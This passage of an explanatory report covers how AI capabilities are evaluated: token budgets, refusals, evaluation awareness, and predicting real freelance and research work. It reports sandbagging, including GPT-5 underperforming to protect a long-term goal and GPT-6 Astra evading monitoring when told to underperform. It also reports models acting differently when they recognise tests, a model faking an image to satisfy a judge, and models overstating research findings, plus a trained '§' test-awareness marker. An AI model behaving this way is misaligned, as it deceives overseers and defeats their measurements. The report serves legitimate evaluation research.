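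The loss can be large, as it was for the small Qwen model with the misplaced answer threshold. To detect such losses, evaluators can try several prompts, including the one the developer recommends. They should choose the best prompt using a separate set of items, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the final score.

Missing or badly connected tools can lower a score too, as they did for the harness with the bare-bones adapter. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that teams of people using Claude Mythos 5.2 in a trial on scientific scenarios had significant operational problems, which came from the product and its tools and not necessarily from the model's ability. In transcripts, such problems often appear as error messages, crashes or repeated attempts to run the same command, while a wrong answer without these signs is stronger evidence of a limit in the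 model itself.

### Small computing budgets

Language models often need many thousands of tokens to work through a problem, and evaluators usually limit how many they can use. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the effect of this limit by running six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows the average gain from raising the limit.

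| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already generous.

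The researchers compared each model's score at the full budget with its score at half of it, and counted the model as having levelled off if the gain was equivalent to less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. For example, a model that scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million is gaining 1 / log₁₀(2), or about 3.3 points, per tenfold increase, so it is still improving. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in a related cybersecurity test were still improving at 50 million, so failures on those tasks are weak evidence of inability. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget, so a bigger one would probably not turn many failures into successes.

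A small budget can also hide how much newer models have improved on older ones. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while those of later models generally kept rising. Stopping every model at a low limit would have understated the newer models' lead.

Sometimes a model uses all its allowed tokens on reasoning and never writes an answer. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), this happened in 42 of 234 responses (17.9%) in one condition with a limit of 1,536 tokens. Evaluators should report empty responses separately, because counting them as wrong would understate the model's accuracy when it does answer, while leaving them out would overstate how dependable the system is.

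A higher effort setting doesn't always improve a model's performance. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. An evaluator who wants the model's best performance has to try more than one setting.

### Refusals and faulty items

When a model refuses to answer, its score depends on how the evaluator handles the refusal. Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. A flagged prompt never reached the model, and the user got either a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the settings.

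*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* compares how different evaluators handled the questions that were blocked when they tested the model. The testing company Vals AI published two scores for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second best of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. It scored 55.56%, which put it in 94th place, when every refusal counted as a failure. On the company's overall index, which contains fewer sensitive questions, the two scores were almost the same (75.14% and 74.92%).

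The higher figure describes a system of two models, and the lower one describes what a user gets without the fallback. Neither shows how well Fable 5 would have answered the blocked questions. Evaluators need a version with fewer restrictions to measure that. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Evaluators also need to check the logs, because Anthropic's Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 there and not in the answer.

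Test items lower a model's score if they have a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or an impossible task. The early version of FrontierMath contained faulty items. Evaluators can find many faults by inspecting the items that every strong model fails, especially those where the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Errors in running a test can distort a score as much as faulty items can. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its published HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra after finding that it had configured the evaluation wrongly.

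### When a model recognises a test

Models often recognise that they are taking a test. Donnelly and colleagues found that the original Qwen3.5-27B model wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be answering a test question on 34.5% of items from the knowledge benchmark MMLU and 44.5% from BIG-Bench Hard. This needn't affect a capability score, because the result is still valid if the model does its best. The score becomes misleading if the model behaves more carefully than it would in ordinary use or performs below its ability (sandbagging).

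Developers now report how often recognition occurs, mostly in tests of behaviour such as deception and sabotage:

| Model and test | What evaluators counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research's tests, extra-high effort | Reasoning that mentions a test | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research's tests, maximum effort | Reasoning that mentions a test | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated internal coding tasks | Reasoning that mentions a test | 9.6% |
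| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's behavioural audits | Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 43% |

The GPT-6 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the Mythos figure from Anthropic's equivalent report, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The two companies counted different things, so the table can't show which model recognises tests more often. It is more useful to compare each model with earlier ones from the same company. At the same effort level, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Three earlier Claude models had rates of 32% to 36% in the audits.

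It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Anthropic says recognition has had only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, which makes the 43% hard to use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short test of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

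OpenAI did try to separate the two. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Stated recognition therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but recognition that the models didn't mention could still have contributed. The experiment by peralice is more direct, because it changed only what the model was told and measured the difference.

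Evaluators sometimes decide that a result is unusable because the model recognised the test. In 2025 Anthropic left out the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was being tested. The company didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem for capability scores. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved. OpenAI found that when GPT-6 Astra was told to underperform, it could evade monitoring designed to detect this. That result isn't evidence that the model underperforms without being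 told to.

An evaluator often can't tell from a poor result alone whether a model lacks an ability or is deliberately failing. Training the model further on a few correct examples can help, because a sudden large improvement suggests that it already had the ability. Researchers test this and other elicitation methods on models they have instructed or trained to underperform, because they know how well those models can really do. A method that works on such a model may still fail on one that learned to underperform in some other way.

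### Detecting recognition that a model doesn't mention

Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

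Researchers can search a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so, but to check a detector they need cases where they know the model recognized one. Donnelly and colleagues created such cases in November 2026 by training Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that print the symbol "§" whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most of the talk about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

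How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and 94.3% when the instructions said that the interaction was an evaluation. When the instructions said that it wasn't an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset tested with this instruction.

The researchers then tested three kinds of detector on activity recorded before the symbol appeared. Linear probes were the simplest. The "Jacobian Lens" estimates which words an activation makes more likely later in the text, and an "Activation Oracle" is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The best versions had median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four datasets. On one dataset, all three performed close to chance. These figures are somewhat inflated because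 the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results.

This is good evidence that the detectors can't yet be trusted on individual conversations, but it comes from one artificially trained model. The symbol tended to appear where the original model had remarked on an exam-like question (a correlation of 0.42), but not where the model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). A detector of that suspicion could therefore be useful even if it failed to predict the symbol.

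Results for groups of conversations are more encouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. This is consistent with the poor results for individual cases, because tests and real conversations also differ in topic and format, which could separate the two groups even if the model hadn't recognised a particular test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, found that what models represent internally about being tested, what they say about it, and how steering changes their behaviour don't match, so an evaluator can't measure one and infer the others.

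### What evaluators should report

A reader can judge these errors only if the evaluators describe the test in detail. They need to report the model version, safeguards, prompt, tools, harness, effort setting and token limit. They also need to state the number of attempts, any feedback between attempts, and whether the score counts the first, last or best answer. They should report how many responses were refusals and how many were empty. Finally, they need to explain how they checked for contamination, faulty items and exploitation of the grader, and report how often the model recognised the test.

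McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets instead of at a single limit, and comparing generations of models over the same range. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the model could probably do better with more computing.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives several of these details:

| What a reader needs to know | What OpenAI reports |
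|---|---|
| Safeguards | It ran its challenging-prompt safety benchmarks without the additional safeguards in its products. |
| Version | Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the model. |
| Comparability | Scores in earlier reports are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. Some results for older models come from later versions of those models. |
| Test recognition | It gives Apollo's rates at two effort settings, and its own rate on simulated coding tasks. |
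| Limits on outside testing | Apollo had three days, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. |
| Corrections | A dated change log records the revised HealthBench results. |

OpenAI ran those safety benchmarks without its product safeguards, so the results measure the model and not the protection that a ChatGPT user gets. Someone who compares Astra's score with a figure from an older report could mistake a change of grader for a change in the model.

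## Predicting performance on new tasks and in real work

A claim that a model can do mathematics or design work is useful in practice only if it predicts results on tasks the model hasn't tried. Predictions tend to get worse as those tasks become less like the original test. For example, ADeLe's demand ratings predicted success less accurately on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, and probes trained on trivia questions did worse on mathematics. Scores on another benchmark are the easiest to predict, followed by success on items too hard for earlier models, and then success in work for a paying client.

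### Filling in missing benchmark scores

Developers often report more than 40 benchmark scores for a new model, and running them all can take days and cost thousands of dollars. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents BenchPress, a method that predicts most of the scores from a few. The paper collects 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

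BenchPress first converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$, which spreads out the scores near 0 and 100. It then rescales each benchmark so that 0 is the average model's result and 1 is one standard deviation above it. On this scale, the prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat z_{mb} = a_m + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $a_m$ is the model's average result on the benchmarks it has taken. The other terms adjust for the kinds of benchmark on which the model does better or worse than its average. A computer chooses two numbers for each model ($u$) and two for each benchmark ($v$) to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The last step turns the prediction back into a percentage.

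Suppose the average score on a coding benchmark is 50%, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A model that is usually one standard deviation above average should score 73%. If its other results show a strength in coding that adds another 0.3 to the log-odds, the prediction rises to 79%.

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, or 7.8% of the true score. Some of this error comes from noise in the published scores, which can change by more than 5 points when only the harness is different.

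They also simulated the release of 27 models, each time using only the scores of models that came out earlier and a few known scores for the new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error on the hidden scores because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median of all 30 errors is about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 hidden scores.

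BenchPress ranked two models correctly on a benchmark 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. A developer can therefore use it to estimate roughly how a new model will score, but someone choosing between two leading models that differ by two points still has to run the benchmark.

Scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others because the benchmarks overlap. A related method predicted hidden scores most accurately with two dimensions. The first, general strength, raises scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates benchmarks such as coding and long documents from those such as competition mathematics and web research. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two dimensions explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no missing scores, but this is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks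 and only six models, and five dimensions would explain all the variation in any table of six models.

Overlap between benchmarks doesn't show that they measure the right thing. A school could probably predict a pupil's marks in ten written exams from two of them, even if none of the exams tested whether the pupil could repair an engine. A shared fault can even make scores easier to predict. If a developer trains a model heavily on short questions with definite answers, its scores on all benchmarks of that type may rise together, and BenchPress will predict them well even if the model has improved at nothing else.

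Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly argue that a benchmark can still be necessary even if its scores are predictable. Running it can show where a model fails and whether the model may have seen the items before. Contamination can also affect predictions. When they gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a missing score, its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 points without them. When given the names, it may have recalled some of the published results.

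### Predicting ability beyond a saturated benchmark

BenchPress can't distinguish two models that both score 100% on every benchmark they have taken. One model's written solutions may still go straight to the answer while the other's include several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences predict success on harder items.

The researchers recreated saturation using past models. They used models released in one half-year as references and tried to predict the abilities of those released in the next. Items that the three best reference models all solved formed the "saturated" set. The researchers used the remaining items to measure the newer models' true ability with item response theory. They gave the predictors only correct solutions to saturated items, so the predictions couldn't be based on counting mistakes.

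In the most successful method, a language model compared two solutions at a time and judged which one showed more ability. The researchers used reference models of known ability to convert these judgments into ability estimates for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores, a 5.3-fold reduction. The square root of this error, which is in the same units as the ability estimates, fell from 1.17 to 0.51, a factor of about 2.3.

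That baseline is easy to beat. Because all the saturated scores are perfect, it gives every new model the average ability of the reference models, as if AI had made no progress in half a year. A baseline that added the usual improvement between half-years would be harder to beat.

The method's advantage also varied by field:

| Field | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, paired comparisons | Statistically significant |
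|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | No |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | No |

The judges relied partly on the models' written reasoning. Hiding it made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. This could be a problem for commercial models, since their developers usually don't release the reasoning. But in a separate coding test with all reasoning hidden, the judges still beat the baseline for all six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

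The method failed badly when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025. In mathematics, the average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other models released in the same period. The judges underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. If an item's slope is 1, a model that is 2.5 units better than predicted has a 92% chance of solving an item it was expected to have a 50% chance of solving. Hiding the reasoning only about halved the squared error, so the unfamiliar length and style of the text can't fully explain the failure.

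This method gave the wrong answer when a new kind of model was much more capable than earlier ones, which is when a safety team would most want a warning. It relies on the link between how a model solves easy items and how well it does on hard ones staying the same across generations of models. Nobody can check this for a new model without testing that model on hard items.

### Paid freelance projects

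Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to measure whether AI agents can complete entire paid freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, worth more than $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours.

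An agent gets the client's instructions and files. In one project, it has to produce a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

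The best agent had a rate of 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, had reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July, but that figure covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

Some of the improvement came from changes to the test setup. The new tests gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that criticised the work until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which charges more per token. The Center for AI Safety set these limits so that few projects would reach them, which makes the comparison fairer than the unequal budgets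 suggest.

For now, the evaluators have to be people. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it matched the human results for four earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure of 6.25%. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture, while its 3D model was misshapen. Catching this requires opening the 3D file in the right program, which is the kind of work that agents still do badly. Researchers had also calibrated the judges of mathematics solutions on older models, but those judges underestimated new models instead of overestimating them.

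In results that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. If these rates cover all 240 projects, the 95% intervals are roughly 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2 and 16% to 26% for the other two, so chance in the choice of projects is very unlikely to explain the gap.

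### How much the general scores foretold

GPT-6 Astra's best-known benchmark results were little help in predicting an automation rate of 21%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5.2's lead couldn't have been predicted from these scores either, because they were so close to the maximum that Fable could do almost no better. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use and is closer to freelance work, Astra scored 72.6%, according to the OpenAI announcement.

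General indices did predict which model would do better. Fable 5.2 is at 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-6 Astra was at 166 in September. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (Le Recul, 2026) gives Astra 53 on what appears to be the same index. It also found that Astra tied with the earlier Fable 5.1 on the current version of the index but trailed it 61 to 66 on an outdated one, so a gap of a few points may depend on which version is used.

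Predicting the size of Fable 5.2's lead is harder. Epoch's formula can convert the eight-point difference in ability into a difference in success, but only if the slope is known. Starting from Astra's 21%, these are the predictions for Fable 5.2:

| Assumed slope of the Remote Labor Index | Predicted rate for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.08, as on WeirdML | 34% |
| 0.12 | 41% |
| 0.21, as on ARC-AGI | 59% |

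The actual rate of 41.3% fits a slope of 0.12, which is an ordinary value, but nobody could have picked it from the general index alone. Estimating the slope requires results from several models on the freelance projects. Astra's 21%, the starting point of the calculation, also came from running the projects. A general ability estimate can therefore help predict how the next model will do on a kind of work that other models have already tried, but it is of little use for predicting success on work that none has tried.

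Small differences on ordinary benchmarks can also become large ones on complete projects. If a client accepts a project only when it meets ten independent requirements, a model that meets each requirement 86% of the time will complete 22% of the projects, and one that meets each 92% of the time will complete 43%. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 barely improved on Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks but made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which this effect may partly explain.

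Other tests of professional work rank these models differently. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 is still slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge assesses finished documents and other work products. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on long tasks from banking, law and consulting, more than three times its rate on freelance projects. The APEX tasks involve documents and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects require visual design or sound. Real work requires too many skills for one test to represent them all.

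Different effort settings also complicate the comparison. Anthropic's 41.3% is for Fable 5.2 at high effort, while Artificial Analysis lists the score of 65 under maximum effort. O'Shei reports that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task at that setting. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) concludes that the model is worth using only at high effort and is less efficient at medium and low. Someone who runs it at lower effort to save money shouldn't expect it to complete 41% of such projects. If the other two models were run with a different effort setting, budget or harness, that would also account for some of the 20-point gap.

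### Research and office work

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a better way of training AI. It compared their results with those of a recent human-invented method that the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their reports.

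Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it or only reconstructed it from memory. The same problem will affect every repeat of the test unless Epoch finds a new method that the latest models haven't read about. The test covered only one invention and two models that didn't already know about it. It is good evidence that those two fell short on this problem, but weak evidence about AI research in general.

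Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its researchers mark the results by the standards they apply to one another. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the marking criteria. This doesn't mean that 65% of the work was good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the standard for an employee.

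Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models are less useful at work than their benchmark scores suggest. Benchmark makers often choose items that separate new models from old ones, without comparing either with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmark.

### Whether general ability carries over to work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right about the chasm, a rising score on a general index will become a worse and worse guide to how well AI does open-ended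 work, because most of the benchmarks behind the index have answers that software can check.

Several results fit this view. METR's time horizons have grown quickly on checkable tasks, yet when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The horizons don't carry over to freelance work. The Center for AI Safety found that, on the freelance projects it tested, models did not succeed less often when the work would take a professional longer. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

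The best evidence on the other side is the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores. No software can check whether a client would accept an animation or a ring design, yet the best acceptance rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. Over roughly the same period, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 24 points from GPT-5's 150. Under Epoch's formula, those two changes imply a slope of about 0.14, close to the 0.12 that fits the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra. Performance on open-ended freelance work has therefore improved about as much as one would expect from the general index, though better harnesses and larger budgets contributed to the rise.

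Astra's scores of 98% on FrontierMath and 21% on freelance projects could simply mean that the projects are harder for it, not that the gap between the two is growing. To show that the gap is growing, one would need to find that it widens across successive generations of models, tested on fixed sets of tasks with the same harness and budget. Percentages would be a poor measure of the gap, because a model already at 98% can hardly improve its score.

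The results also don't fit the distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks very well. Epoch could measure exactly how much a new training method helped, but the models still did badly at inventing one. The freelance projects have no such measure, yet Fable 5.2 completed two-fifths of them. This may be because most freelance projects call for known techniques, while a new training method requires a new idea. If so, a firm that wants to know whether a model's general scores apply to its own work should ask how much of that work requires new ideas, as well as whether software can check it.

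Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could be right about the pace of change even if there is no chasm. An architect may have a model that can draw an acceptable floor plan and still need months to decide who checks the drawings and who is liable for mistakes. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure those delays, so a high automation rate is much stronger evidence of what a model can do for a client than of how soon clients will use it.
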